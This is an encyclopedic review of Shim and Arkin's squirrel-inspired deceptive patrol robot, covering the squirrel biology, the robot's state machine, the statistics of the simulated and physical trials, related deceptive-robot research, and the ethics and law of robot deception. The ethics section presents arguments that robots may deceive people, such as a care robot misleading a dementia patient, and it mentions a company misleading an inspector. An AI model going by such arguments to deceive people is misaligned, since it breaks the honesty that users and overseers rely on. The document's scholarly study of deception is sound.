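# Shim and Arkin's squirrel-inspired deceptive robot (2012)

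## The squirrel behaviour and the Georgia Tech project

In *Biologically-Inspired Deceptive Behavior for a Robot*, Shim and Arkin (2012) programmed a simulated robot to guard stored items by visiting empty storage sites whenever a rival robot was in view. The rival took 10.4 minutes on average to find a real store and begin robbing it, compared with 7.69 minutes when the guard did not use deception.

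Jaeeun Shim was a doctoral student of Ronald Arkin at the Georgia Institute of Technology (Georgia Tech), where Arkin's laboratory had already worked on robots that mislead an opponent. Shim and Arkin based this project on the eastern grey squirrel, a common North American tree squirrel that buries nuts for the winter and loses many of them to thieves. They called the guarding robot the squirrel robot and the thieving robot the competitor robot.

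### Hoarding and theft

Biologists call a place where an animal stores food a cache, and theft from it by a competitor pilferage. How an animal can defend its food depends on how it spreads the food out. Robin and Jacobs (2022), in *The socioeconomics of food hoarding in wild squirrels*, describe a range from larder hoarding to scatter hoarding. A larder hoarder makes many deposits at one site, such as a nest that it defends. A scatter hoarder makes each cache with a single deposit, though it may move the food later.

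The North American red squirrel lives on conifer cones and stores them in a larder. The cold, wet heap of cone scales that builds up under its perch preserves new cones for years, so the heap is worth defending. Grey squirrels live largely on acorns and other nuts, which sprout within months and come in large crops one year and small ones the next. No patch of such trees is worth defending, so grey squirrels scatter their hoards, a strategy Robin and Jacobs call "the best of a bad job".

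According to Newman's (2008) National Wildlife Federation article *Baffling the Bandits*, a grey squirrel buries thousands of nuts a year, one at a time, across a home range of up to seven acres. It cannot watch them all, and blue jays and other grey squirrels dig some of them up. By some estimates, certain squirrels lose as much as a quarter of their stored food to their own species.

Shim and Arkin give a different rule. They say an animal keeps a larder when its competitors are weaker or belong to its own species, and scatters its caches when they are stronger or belong to another species. The grey squirrel fits this rule badly, because it scatters its food even though other grey squirrels rob it heavily.

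### The fake burials

Michael Steele, a biologist at Wilkes University in Pennsylvania, discovered the behaviour by accident. He told Newman that in the early 1980s he sent students to dig up seeds the team had just watched squirrels bury, and the students had trouble finding some of them. Closer observation showed that a squirrel sometimes dug a hole, kept the nut in its teeth, covered the hole vigorously and left with the nut. Steele, Sylvia Halkin of Central Connecticut State University and several colleagues published a study of the behaviour in the journal *Animal Behaviour* in 2008. They called it deceptive caching, which means covering an empty spot as though it held food.

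They watched two wild populations, which behaved differently. In Pennsylvania, a squirrel would make one or more empty holes before hiding the nut. The Connecticut squirrels usually buried the food first, then moved away and pulled leaves or soil over a second spot, sometimes without digging there. Halkin told Newman that the difference raises the question of where the habit comes from. Squirrels might learn it from one another or by trial and error, inherit a tendency to it, or develop it in response to something in their local surroundings.

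The researchers ran 500 observational trials over several years, according to Northern Woodlands' *Sneaky Squirrels*. In the basic version, they offered a squirrel acorns and noted whether it ate or hid each one and, if it hid the acorn, how far away. They then repeated this while also recording the distance to the nearest other squirrel.

Squirrels faked burials infrequently, according to the 2008 paper as quoted in *Gray Squirrels and Acorns*, a blog post by Sileo (2015). A press report reproduced in *Do Eastern grey squirrels pretend to bury nuts in the ground?*, a question-and-answer thread, gives rates of 13 per cent "of the time" at one site and 22 per cent at the other, with more fake burials in autumn and when other squirrels were within 20 metres. These figures are second-hand, and "of the time" could refer to nuts, burials or visits.

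The main reason to call the habit deceptive is that squirrels cover empty holes more often when other squirrels are nearby. Grey squirrels often scratch at the ground and give up before they settle on a spot, so a squirrel that covered empty holes just as often when alone might only be changing its mind. The season makes this evidence harder to interpret, because squirrels tend to have more company in autumn, when they gather at the same fallen nuts.

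Steele tested whether fake burials protect food by having people watch squirrels bury acorns and then try to find them. Newman reports that when the squirrel had made fake burials, people found the acorns only one time in ten, and even the successful searches took more than twice as long as searches for plainly buried food. She gives no success rate for plain burials, so the size of the drop is unclear. But Northern Woodlands reports that fake burials did lower the chance of discovery, as did digging up a nut and reburying it elsewhere.

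A larger reservation is that empty holes that fool students may not fool squirrels or chipmunks. People search by eye and memory, but these animals also search by smell. Robin and Jacobs cite field work in which chipmunks robbed more caches in humid air, which makes scents easier to follow.

The researchers also robbed caches to see how the owners would respond. According to the list Sileo quotes from the paper, the squirrels covered sites where they had cached nothing, put nuts where observers could not see or reach them (under bushes, in tree cavities, in mud), and ate nuts they might have stored. Halkin told Newman about a squirrel that saw her digging up one of its caches in winter. It had buried another nut in the snow nearby, where a smear of dirt showed the spot, and it came back, dug that nut up and hid it under a bush. Squirrels clearly adjust to theft, but it is harder to tell from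 these robberies whether they react to the sight of a thief or only to the loss of food, since the two happened together.

In the 2008 paper, Steele and colleagues thought it premature to call the behaviour cognitively tactical, although they considered it consistent with some definitions of tactical deception. The term refers to ordinary behaviour that an animal uses out of its usual context so that another animal misreads it. Two years later, in a *New York Times* article by Natalie Angier that *Squirrel game theory* (2010) excerpts, Steele counted deceptive caching as tactical deception without qualification.

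### Squirrels before an audience

Other research provides good evidence that grey squirrels hide food differently when a rival is near, but less evidence that they fake burials. In field work in England that Robin and Jacobs review, wild grey squirrels spaced their caches farther apart and turned their backs when other squirrels were nearby. They did neither around crows or related birds, even though such birds also rob caches. Cape ground squirrels in southern Africa cached more when their neighbours were paying less attention.

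Fox squirrels, close relatives of the grey squirrel, spend longer covering their caches when other squirrels are present. Delgado, Nicholas, Petrie and colleagues (2014), in *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, measured an average of 7.1 seconds per cache with others present and 5.1 seconds without.

All of these behaviours conceal information, as when a squirrel turns its back. Covering an empty hole instead gives false information, and the evidence for it still comes mainly from the Pennsylvania and Connecticut animals. British field workers watching the same species had not seen it. Robin and Jacobs do not mention it, but their review is short and covers mostly recent work, so the omission may mean little.

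Changing behaviour around rivals doesn't require much thought. In *Behavioral flexibility vs. rules of thumb*, Leaver, Jayne and Lea (2017) studied how wild grey squirrels in England weigh the danger of predators against that of theft. The squirrels seemed to follow fixed rules instead of tracking the current risk. This may make their behaviour easier to copy in software, where fixed rules are the easiest thing to write.

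### From fake burial to false patrol

Shim and Arkin cite the 2008 study but describe the behaviour rather differently. In their summary, a tree squirrel that has finished hoarding patrols its caches and checks on the food. If a potential competitor is nearby, the squirrel visits several empty cache sites instead, which confuses the competitor about where the food is. Once the competitor has left, the squirrel moves its food if any has been stolen. The robot likewise makes a true patrol, moving between the caches that hold items, until it detects the competitor robot, and then switches to a deceptive patrol of empty sites.

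Newman, Northern Woodlands and the list that Sileo quotes from the paper all place the deception earlier, during caching, when a squirrel with food to hide covers a spot where it has left none. None of them describes a squirrel that changes its patrol because a rival has appeared. Shim and Arkin cite no other source for the patrol, and it may be a loose paraphrase of the fake burials.

Grey squirrels do return to their caches. Steele told Newman that in one crowded study area a cache stayed in its original place for only about three days, and Angier's article reports that he saw single seeds reburied as many as five times. But on these visits the squirrels return to move the nuts rather than to inspect them.

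The patrol version spread more widely than the original. Georgia Tech repeated it in a news release as a finding that Arkin's team had learned from biological research, and IEEE Spectrum's *Robots Learn Deceptive Behaviors from Squirrels* repeated it for engineers. Many people who know the robot probably learned about the squirrels' behaviour from this version.

A second mismatch concerns the caches. In Shim and Arkin's worked example, the squirrel robot has three real caches, one holding ten items and the others one each. By Robin and Jacobs's definition, a cache of ten separate deposits is a small larder. This matters for the strategy because a robot can easily patrol three caches, but a squirrel cannot patrol thousands of single nuts. Shim and Arkin also acknowledge that they had no field data on how a squirrel chooses among empty sites, so they made every choice equally likely.

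None of this matters much for the engineering, because the robot's performance depends on its program and its opponent. It does weaken the suggestion that the strategy has already been tested in nature. Steele's searchers lost time to false burials, but nobody in that experiment lost time by following a squirrel around empty sites, so the field result for false burials does not automatically apply to visits to empty sites.

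### What counts as deception

Shim and Arkin take their definition from Bond and Robinson, who in 1988 described deception as "a false communication that tends to benefit the communicator". The definition requires a signal that misinforms and, on the whole, benefits the sender, but the sender doesn't need to have a mind. An insect that looks like a twig can qualify, and Shim and Arkin include camouflage and mimicry among their examples as cases of deceiving without knowing it.

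They also quote the psychologist Aldert Vrij, whose definition is much more demanding. He defines deception as a deliberate attempt, without forewarning, to make someone believe something the deceiver thinks is false, for gain at the other's expense. A lie that nobody believes still counts under this definition, but a kind of signal that never helped its sender would not count under Bond and Robinson's.

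Whether the squirrel robot's behaviour counts as deception depends largely on the definition. It meets Bond and Robinson's test if the robot's stops at empty sites pass for stops at full ones and the robot benefits from them. The extra minutes in the timing result therefore measure how well the trick works and are also part of the evidence that it is deception.

The robot fails Vrij's test because its program has a trigger for the presence of a competitor but nothing that represents what the competitor believes. One could reasonably answer that the programmers make the deliberate attempt, but then the robot is their instrument and not itself a deceiver. The squirrels are harder to classify. Their fake burials easily meet Bond and Robinson's definition, provided they fool other squirrels as well as people, but the field evidence is not enough to tell whether they meet Vrij's.

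### The Navy programme

The US Office of Naval Research funded the work, which Arkin presents in *Robots that Need to Mislead* as one of three lines of research on deception for the Navy. In the first, Alan Wagner and Arkin used game theory and a psychological theory of how people's interests depend on one another to let a robot playing hide-and-seek decide when and how to deceive its pursuer. In another, described in *Mobbing Behavior and Deceit and Its Role in Bio-inspired Autonomous Robotic Agents*, Davis and Arkin (2012) used simulation to study the role of bluffing in groups modelled on the Arabian babbler, a desert bird that joins others to harass larger predators.

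For the squirrel project, Shim and Arkin had in mind a military robot that must keep an adversary from discovering a protected site. They expected it to face both human opponents and other machines, but they gave the squirrel robot a much simpler opponent. This was a single robot that wandered until it found the squirrel robot, then watched how long the squirrel robot stood still.

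## How the two robots decide what to do

Each robot runs a finite state acceptor, a program made of behaviours, called states, and triggers that switch the robot between them. Shim and Arkin built both programs in MissionLab, a software package from Arkin's laboratory. The user draws the states and triggers on a screen, and MissionLab turns the drawing into code. According to the Georgia Tech Mobile Robot Laboratory's *User Manual for MissionLab version 7.0* (2006), the user can run the same program in simulation and then on a real robot.

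MacKenzie, Arkin and Cameron's *Multiagent Mission Specification and Execution* explains the method with a robot that collects empty drink cans. The robot starts in a state where it searches for a can. When it sees one, it switches to a state where it picks the can up, and once it is holding the can, it switches to searching for a recycling basket. If it drops the can on the way, it returns to the previous state and tries again. Each state combines several simpler behaviours. For example, the squirrel robot steers around obstacles while it heads for a cache.

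The squirrel robot has three main states: caching, true patrol and deceptive patrol. Unlike the squirrels that Shim and Arkin describe, it does not move its food after a theft. It also never chases or blocks the competitor robot, and responds to it only by changing where it goes itself.

### Filling the caches

The squirrel robot starts by wandering until it sees a food item, which it recognises by its yellow colour. It picks the item up, chooses a cache, carries the item there and drops it. *Robot Deception and Squirrel Behavior*, a 2014 report by Shim and Arkin that describes the program in more detail, says that the robot chooses the cache at random, using a fixed probability for each one. Shim and Arkin set these probabilities arbitrarily. They left it to future work to have the robot favour the safer caches.

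Caching ends when any one cache holds more than a set number of items, so the preset probabilities largely determine how uneven the caches are when patrolling begins. Equal probabilities would usually leave similar numbers of items in each cache, while a strong bias towards one cache would produce something like Shim and Arkin's worked example, in which cache 1 holds ten items and caches 2 and 3 hold one each.

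### The true patrol

The robot now moves from cache to cache. At each one it stands still for one second per stored item, then picks its next stop at random, with fuller caches more likely. The transition probability, meaning the chance that a robot at cache i goes next to cache j, is:

P(i → j) = (items at j) ÷ (items at all caches except i)

The denominator leaves out cache i because the robot cannot choose the cache where it is. When the robot is at cache 2, the other caches hold eleven items, ten of them at cache 1. It therefore goes to cache 1 with probability 10/11 and to cache 3 with probability 1/11. At the start of the patrol, the robot is not at any cache, so the denominator includes all twelve items.

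| Robot is at | Goes to cache 1 (10 items) | Goes to cache 2 (1 item) | Goes to cache 3 (1 item) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| Cache 1 | – | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Cache 2 | 10/11 | – | 1/11 |
| Cache 3 | 10/11 | 1/11 | – |

The robot chooses its next cache by generating a random number between 0 and 1. At cache 2, it goes to cache 1 if the number is below 10/11 and to cache 3 if the number is higher. Arkin's laboratory had already used such random transitions in a model of wolves hunting elk.

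The corrected version of the 2012 paper gives the right formula. The 2014 report twice prints it with a sum that leaves out the destination, j, instead of the current location, i. In the example, this gives a "probability" of 10/2, or 5, for going from cache 2 to cache 1. From cache 1, the probabilities of going to caches 2 and 3 would be 1/11 each, which add up to 2/11 instead of 1. A footnote in the 2012 paper dates its correction to September 2014, a month after the report. The paper's table of probabilities matches the corrected formula after rounding, so the mistake was probably in the printed equation and not in the robot's code.

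The formula also gives the share of visits that each cache receives over a long patrol. The robot can reach cache 1 only from cache 2 or 3, and from either one it goes to cache 1 with probability 10/11. If v is cache 1's share, then v = (10/11) × (1 − v), so v = 10/21, or about 48 per cent. Caches 2 and 3 split the rest equally, at about 26 per cent each.

Cache 1 holds 83 per cent of the items but gets less than half the visits. No cache can get more than half of the visits, because the robot has to go somewhere else after every stop. An observer who only counted visits would see that cache 1 was visited most but would underestimate how much it held.

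An observer can learn much more from dwell time, the time the robot stands still at a site. In an average run of 42 visits, the robot makes 20 stops of ten seconds at cache 1 and 22 stops of one second at the others, so it spends 200 of its 222 standing seconds, or about 90 per cent, at cache 1. The robot rarely makes two short stops in a row, so someone who watches any two consecutive stops has a 95 per cent chance of seeing a ten-second one.

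Anyone who times the robot's stops during the true patrol can therefore work out where the main store is. Shim and Arkin modelled the stops on their account of a squirrel checking its food, but the robot only waits during a stop. A robot that paused for one second at every cache would reveal far less, even without deception.

### The deceptive patrol

The squirrel robot switches to deceptive patrol when its camera detects the competitor robot's orange marker. It returns to true patrol when the competitor robot is no longer in view.

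Because the robot chooses among the empty sites with equal probability, each of three sites gets a third of the visits over time.

This makes the deceptive patrol a poor imitation of the true one, at least when the real stores are as uneven as in the example. A careful observer could notice that the robot favours one site on the true patrol but none on the deceptive one. The decoy would be more convincing if the robot made most of its long stops at one empty site. The competitor robot in these trials keeps no statistics on the patrols, so it cannot use the difference.

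It is less clear how long the squirrel robot stands at an empty site. The 2012 paper gives two rules. In its text, the robot waits one second per item at every site it patrols, so it would not stop at an empty one. Its table of states instead bases the time on "the inverted probabilities of true patrol", a phrase Shim and Arkin do not define. The phrase suggests long stops where the true patrol would make short ones, but the empty sites hold no items from which to calculate the time. In 2014, Shim and Arkin wrote that they had set the time empirically, presumably by adjusting it until it worked, but they do not give the value.

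### The competitor robot

The competitor robot looks for the squirrel robot and times its stops instead of searching for food directly. If a stop lasts longer than a threshold, the competitor treats the place as a cache and goes there to steal. If the squirrel robot moves on sooner, the competitor goes back to wandering.

The programmers set this threshold by hand, at three seconds in the trials with physical robots. In the example, a three-second threshold would pick out cache 1 every time and miss both small caches, where the squirrel robot stops for only one second. The squirrel robot's longest stops would therefore lead the competitor robot straight to the largest store.

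In the 2012 version, the competitor robot stays at the site until it has finished stealing, which takes longer when there are more items. The physical robot also checks the site by colour. If it finds food there, it reports success; otherwise, it returns to wandering.

The competitor robot has only a timer and a threshold, so a squirrel robot that broke down for four seconds in an empty corner would also trigger it. IEEE Spectrum explained that the trick works because "all the pilferer knows is that squirrel robots like to visit caches", but this overstates the competitor robot's knowledge.

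The missing dwell times matter because the competitor robot responds only to stops longer than the threshold. If the squirrel robot stops at empty sites for longer than that, the competitor robot goes to the wrong place and wastes time there, which makes the stop a false signal under Bond and Robinson's definition. If the stops are shorter, the competitor robot ignores them, and the deceptive patrol works only by keeping the squirrel robot away from its real caches. That would still delay a theft, as driving in circles would, but it would be closer to hiding information than to giving false information.

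### How the competitor robot still finds the store

While the squirrel robot can see the competitor robot, it visits only empty sites. The competitor robot can identify a real cache only by watching the squirrel robot make a long stop there. If both programs ran as described, the competitor robot could steal from a real cache only after watching the squirrel robot stop there, which the squirrel robot does only when it has not detected the competitor robot or has not yet reacted to it.

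This can happen at the beginning of an encounter, if the competitor robot sees the squirrel robot first. It can also happen at the end, because the squirrel robot stops its deceptive patrol when it can no longer see the competitor robot. A competitor that is partly hidden or has a better camera may still be watching when the squirrel robot goes back to its real caches.

The first stop after the return is especially risky. The squirrel robot is coming from an empty site, so the formula has no current cache to exclude. If the robot uses the starting probabilities in the table above, it goes straight to the fullest cache five times out of six and stays there for ten seconds.

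The published program has no waiting period to reduce this risk. The squirrel robot could continue the deceptive patrol for a few minutes after losing sight of its rival, or visit a small cache first. Either change would leave the real caches unchecked for longer, but this is a small drawback because the robot does nothing about theft anyway.

### No model of the other robot

The earlier hide-and-seek robot from Arkin's laboratory keeps a model of its opponent, unlike the squirrel robot and the competitor robot. In *Acting Deceptively* (Wagner and Arkin, 2011), the robot hides in one of three corridors while an enemy searches for it. It has a table of what each side gains or loses for every combination of hiding place and search. Its model of the searcher lists the searcher's possible actions and what each would be worth to the searcher. Before leaving false evidence, such as tracks to the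 wrong corridor, the robot predicts how that evidence would change the searcher's choice.

The squirrel robot changes its behaviour in the same way whatever its opponent is like, without making any such calculation. Shim, in *Bio-inspired Robot Deception*, calls this method misdirection and describes the change in behaviour as implicit communication.

Wagner and Arkin argue that deception works only if the deceiver has specific knowledge of its target, though this knowledge need not be explicit. They give the example of coloured camouflage, which depends on the enemy seeing colour and so does nothing against a robot that uses infrared. The squirrel robot depends on a similar assumption, that its opponent takes long stops as a sign of food. Shim and Arkin knew this was true because they had programmed the opponent. An opponent that had watched the squirrel robot carry its food to the caches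 would have no reason to follow it to an empty site.

Later work took the observer's point of view into account much more fully. In *Deceptive robot motion*, Dragan, Holladay and Srinivasa (2015) programmed a robot to hide which of several objects it was about to reach for. Their program assumes that an observer expects the robot to move efficiently, and so will think an object is an unlikely target if the robot's path would be a long detour to it. The robot estimates how likely each target seems to the observer at every point along a path, then chooses a path that keeps the apparent likelihood of the real target low. It often moves towards the wrong object first.

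Even with this more sophisticated method, Dragan and colleagues found that the best strategy for a single encounter stopped working when the robot had to deceive people repeatedly. Arkin likewise wrote in 2012 that keeping up a deception for longer would require much richer models of the target. The squirrel robot can fool its competitor with the same empty site throughout a trial because the competitor keeps no record of where it found nothing.

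## What the simulated and physical trials found

Shim and Arkin measured how long the deceptive patrol delayed theft by timing each simulated run until the competitor robot found a real cache and began to steal from it. They ran the simulation 30 times with the deceptive patrol and 30 times without it. In the runs without deception, the squirrel robot kept patrolling its real caches even when the competitor was in view.

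Shim and Arkin placed three caches and three empty sites arbitrarily on the simulated map and scattered food items at random. Apart from the number of stored items, which varied from run to run, the two conditions differed only in whether the robot used the deceptive patrol.

### The delay in simulation

| | With deceptive patrol | Without deceptive patrol |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 30 | 30 |
| Mean time to theft | 10.4 minutes | 7.69 minutes |
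| Standard deviation | 3.04 minutes | 2.91 minutes |
| Shortest and longest of the ten published times | 5.92 and 15 minutes | 3.13 and 12.03 minutes |

The deceptive patrol delayed the theft by 2.71 minutes on average, or 35 per cent. Shim and Arkin compared the two sets of runs with a Student's t-test and got a p-value of 0.0009. If the patrol had no effect, a gap at least this large would occur less than once in a thousand such experiments.

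Shim and Arkin give no margin of error for the delay, but their figures are enough to calculate one. The standard error of the difference is √(3.04²/30 + 2.91²/30), or about 0.77 minutes, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 1.2 to 4.3 minutes. The effect size, which is the delay divided by the typical spread of the run times, is about 0.9. Researchers conventionally call anything above 0.8 large.

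Individual runs still varied a great deal. Shim and Arkin published the times of the first ten runs in each condition. These average 10.5 minutes with the deceptive patrol and 7.7 minutes without it, so they are probably typical of the rest. The shortest deceptive run ended sooner than seven of the ten ordinary runs. When every deceptive run is compared with every ordinary one, the deceptive run lasted longer in 76 of the 100 pairs.

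The small p-value applies only to this setting. A few hundred more simulated runs would have been easy to add and would probably have made the p-value smaller, but they would not have shown whether the delay also occurs on a larger map, with a different threshold or against a faster thief. Shim and Arkin describe one map and do not report varying any of these.

Shim and Arkin also do not say when they started timing. If they started while the squirrel robot was still collecting food, each time includes a period unrelated to patrolling, and the delay would be more than 35 per cent of the patrol itself.

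All 20 published runs ended in a theft. The deceptive patrol only delayed theft. Shim and Arkin do not report how much the competitor robot took.

### The physical robots

For their 2014 report, Shim and Arkin tried the program on two Pioneer robots, a wheeled model common in research laboratories. The squirrel robot had a camera with a 360-degree view. Laboratory space was limited, so they set out only two caches, marked by blue baskets, and three empty sites, marked by yellow cones. They also skipped the food collecting and assumed the baskets were already full.

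With only two caches, the squirrel robot drove back and forth between them on its true patrol. It did not need the formula that favours fuller caches, so these trials tested less of the program than the simulation did.

In the first phase, an experimenter drove the competitor robot towards the squirrel robot by remote control. When the squirrel robot detected the orange ball on the competitor robot, it stopped its true patrol and visited the empty sites until the competitor robot left. This showed that the switch to deceptive patrolling worked on real hardware, but because a person was steering the competitor robot, the trial could not show that the deception fooled it.

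In the second phase, the competitor robot ran its own program, with a threshold of three seconds. It succeeded if it found a real cache within a time limit, which Shim and Arkin varied from one to ten minutes. They report the number of successful thefts out of five for each limit:

| Time limit (minutes) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With deceptive patrol | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
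| Without deceptive patrol | 0 | 2 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Results in the two conditions differed only at three minutes (two thefts versus five) and four minutes (three versus five). Given five minutes or more, the competitor robot succeeded every time in both conditions.

Shim and Arkin report no significance test for these counts. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p-values of about 0.17 for the difference at three minutes and 0.44 at four. Neither difference is convincing by itself. The physical results are in the same direction as the simulated ones but add little statistical evidence.

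The number of runs is not entirely clear. Shim and Arkin seem to have made five new runs for every limit in each condition, or 100 in all, but they could instead have made five long runs in each condition and noted which thefts had happened by each minute.

The average delay is about one minute on either reading of the table. If the table records when thefts happened, and each theft is placed in the middle of its minute, the average time to theft is 3.1 minutes with the deceptive patrol and 2.1 without. That is nearly 50% longer, a somewhat larger gain than in the simulation, but chance could have affected this result far more.

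The robots' speeds probably affected the delay too. Shim and Arkin set the squirrel robot's maximum speed to 1.5 and the competitor's to 1.0, without stating the units. A slow competitor loses more time on each wasted trip, so a faster one might have found the store sooner.

### The swapped equations

Shim and Arkin summarised each row of the table with a curve of this form:

y = 5 − b × e^(−cx)

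Here y is the number of thefts out of five, x is the time limit in minutes, and b and c are the values that best fit the counts. The curve rises towards five, and rises faster when c is larger.

They print y = 5 − 12.86e^(−0.9x) for the trials with the deceptive patrol and y = 5 − 8.06e^(−0.45x) for the trials without it. These equations are under the wrong headings. Substituting three minutes for x makes the mistake plain:

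| | Actual thefts at 3 minutes | Equation as printed | Equations swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| With deceptive patrol | 2 | 4.1 | 2.9 |
| Without deceptive patrol | 5 | 2.9 | 4.1 |

As printed, the equations imply that the deceptive patrol helped the thief. Swapping the equations brings both predictions closer to the counts and puts them in the right order.

The "convergence rates" printed below the equations are in the correct columns. Shim and Arkin calculate each rate as 1 divided by the exponent's coefficient, which gives −2.2188 with the deceptive patrol and −1.1035 without it. These match the coefficients −0.45 and −0.9. Without their minus signs, the rates are time constants in minutes. The curve takes about 2.2 minutes with the deceptive patrol, and about 1.1 minutes without it, to cover about 63 per cent of its remaining distance to five.

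Both curves start from zero thefts just after one minute and then climb at different speeds. Adding that first minute to the time constants gives average times to theft of about 3.3 minutes with the deceptive patrol and 2.2 without it. This is again a difference of roughly one minute, so the patrol did not double the time to theft. The curves are also based on very little data, and eight of the ten counts without the deceptive patrol are fives.

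### What caused the delay

When the squirrel robot switches to the deceptive patrol, it begins visiting empty sites and no longer visits the real caches. Either change alone could delay a theft. Shim and Arkin compared the deceptive patrol only with a robot that kept visiting its caches in full view of the thief, which is about the worst thing a guard could do against this opponent.

A third condition would have separated the two effects. The squirrel robot could have stayed away from its caches while the competitor robot was in view, but kept moving, never stopping for longer than the threshold. If the deceptive patrol had delayed theft for longer than this, the extra delay would have come from the false stops at empty sites.

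Shim and Arkin also do not report, in either of their accounts, how often the competitor robot drove to an empty site or how much time it lost there. Georgia Tech announced in its news release that the squirrel robot had "lured" the competitor to the false locations, which may well have happened.

This gap also leaves it unclear whether the behaviour meets Bond and Robinson's definition of deception. The simulation is good evidence that the squirrel robot benefited from the whole change in behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it benefited from the false part.

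Shim and Arkin did not test an even simpler strategy, in which the squirrel robot fills its caches, drives away and never returns. If the programs ran as described, the squirrel robot would lose nothing, because the competitor robot would have no stops to time.

A real guard patrols partly to raise an alarm or chase off a thief. The squirrel robot can do neither, so the trials include the main drawback of patrolling but neither of these benefits.

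### An opponent that never learns

In his 2012 overview, Arkin wrote that the deceptive patrol had, "not surprisingly", worked. He cautioned that research on robot deception was at an early stage, and that researchers needed to study it much further before making definite claims about its value, particularly outside "simple one-shot deception scenarios".

Even a very small memory would have made the competitor robot harder to fool. If the physical version had remembered where it found no food, it could have ruled out all three empty sites after three wasted trips, and any later long stop at a marked site would have indicated a real cache. It could also have looked for the blue baskets directly, since it already used colour to check for food.

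In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) showed how a fixed deception can become less effective against an opponent that learns. They simulated an agent crossing a grid towards one of five possible destinations. An observer, a small neural network, saw about the first half of each route and guessed the agent's destination. After each journey, the observer received the full route and the correct answer, and adjusted its predictions.

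One agent took much the same misleading route each time. It did fairly well at first, because the observer had trained only on honest routes, but its advantage faded over 400 journeys. By the last journey, the observer could identify the destination early in the route. Another agent kept changing its routes and tried to anticipate what the observer would learn next. It stayed harder to predict, but its journeys were slightly longer.

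Cao and colleagues also added pirates that chased the agent towards the destination the observer rated most likely. As the observer gained experience, the pirates caught every kind of agent more often, but they caught the anticipating agent least often.

The squirrel robot is closer to the agent with the fixed route, because its empty sites never change. The comparison isn't exact, since a thief would not normally receive the right answer after every attempt, but it still learns something useful when it arrives at an empty site.

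The trials also involved only one guard and one thief. In 2012 Shim and Arkin said that a more realistic version should include several robots. By 2014 they were calling the one-against-one case realistic, though they still wanted a more general version. More robots could help either side. One thief could follow the guard while another waited near a suspected cache, or one guard could mislead a thief while another watched the cache.

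A later Georgia Tech project, *EAGER CNS Misdirection in Robot Teams Exploiting Organizational Principles for Operational Advantage*, deals with misdirecting teams rather than guarding a cache. It aims to draw a whole group of robots to a place that benefits their adversaries. Its models include shills (robots planted to help mislead the group) and others that work against the misdirection.

### Replication

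No independent group appears to have published a replication of the simulation or the physical trials. The same laboratory ran the 2014 trials with much the same program, so they extend the original work without independently checking it.

MissionLab is free for research, which should make the simulation fairly easy to repeat, but anyone repeating it would have to guess several settings, including the competitor robot's threshold and how long the squirrel robot stands at an empty site. A wrong guess about either could change the result completely.

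Other researchers have studied deceptive patrols for different tasks. In *On the Power and Limitations of Deception in Multi-Robot Adversarial Patrolling* (2017), Talmor and Agmon considered robots guarding a perimeter against a rational intruder who can see only part of it. The robots try to look more numerous than they are.

Talmor and Agmon proved that robots circling at a constant speed in one direction cannot keep up this illusion forever. A robot that leaves the visible stretch cannot reach the other end in time to pass for the next one. Robots that turn back at random moments can maintain the illusion, but they can only pass for fewer than twice their real number.

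In *Deceptive Stochastic Patrolling via Markov Chain Lifting*, John, Díaz-García and colleagues (2026) started from patrols like the squirrel robot's, in which the next stop depends only on the present one and on chance. They added hidden information, so a robot could behave differently at the same place depending on, for example, the direction it came from. An intruder who sees only the robot's position can then underestimate how well it patrols.

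In their example of a four-location corridor, the hidden information cut the average time to reach an intruder from about 4.2 moves to 2.6. The improvement comes from how the robot moves, and it would remain even against an intruder who knew exactly how the patrol worked.

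## The ethical debate and how the study has been used

Shim and Arkin ended the 2012 paper by asking whether a robot may ethically deceive humans for any purpose, and left the answer to a wider discussion. Arkin had tried to start that discussion a year earlier, after the laboratory's hide-and-seek robot drew more attention than he expected. *Time* named the robot one of the 50 best inventions of 2010, while a writer for *Wired* suggested that the researchers had made "a terrible, terrible mistake".

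### Arkin's arguments

Arkin's short 2011 paper, *The Ethics of Robotic Deception*, begins with an argument from duty. If people have a right to honesty from robots, it is wrong for a robot to lie to them, even when the lie does good. Kant held this view of lying in general.

Arkin then argues from consequences that a rescue robot might need to calm a panicking victim, and a care robot might need to mislead a patient with dementia to keep that patient safe. He adds that the intention in these cases is good even by the standard of duty-based ethics. This is a weak reply to Kant, who condemned even a lie told to a murderer to protect the intended victim.

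There is some evidence that deception can help the person deceived. *To Deceive or Not to Deceive*, by Cruz, Chen and colleagues, describes a rehabilitation system that got patients to work harder by showing them less effort than they were making. But it also cites many studies in which people trusted a robot less after realising it had deceived them. Anyone who defends a kind lie by its results must also consider this loss of trust.

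On military use, Arkin quotes Sun Tzu and Machiavelli and points out that the US Army has a field manual on battlefield deception. This shows that soldiers accept deception, but not that it is right. He worries more that the research will spread to civilian life, which he calls "leakage" in his 2012 overview.

Nothing in the squirrel robot's program is specifically military, so civilians could easily use it too. A warehouse could run the same patrol to mislead burglars, which few people would mind, but a company could also run it to mislead an inspector.

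Arkin says he wants people to discuss whether robot deception is justified, but he does not say whether it is. He later did the same in *Ethics of Robotic Deception* (2018), published in Technology and Society, and his laboratory kept building deceptive robots in the meantime.

### Ruses and perfidy

The modern law of war forbids some kinds of deception and allows others. Article 37 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an enemy by perfidy. Perfidy means leading the enemy to believe that they are legally required to give protection, or entitled to receive it, with the intent to betray that belief. Examples include pretending to surrender, to be wounded or to be a civilian.

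The same article permits ruses, which mislead the enemy without abusing legal protection. Its examples are camouflage, decoys, mock operations and misinformation. The United States has not ratified the Protocol, but it is bound by the older Hague Regulations, which also forbid treacherous killing and permit ruses.

A robot that guarded ammunition by visiting empty depots would be using a decoy. Its stops would mislead the enemy about where the ammunition was, but not about anyone's legal protection. Even luring soldiers to an empty depot and ambushing them would normally be a ruse. It would be perfidy for the robot to carry a red cross so that soldiers let it approach, and then attack them.

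A ruse is lawful only if it breaks no other rule. A decoy can endanger bystanders, because an enemy who believes that a barn holds ammunition may shell it. Shim and Arkin placed the empty sites on their simulated map arbitrarily, but an army could not do so, because Article 58 of the Protocol requires each side to take feasible precautions to protect civilians under its control.

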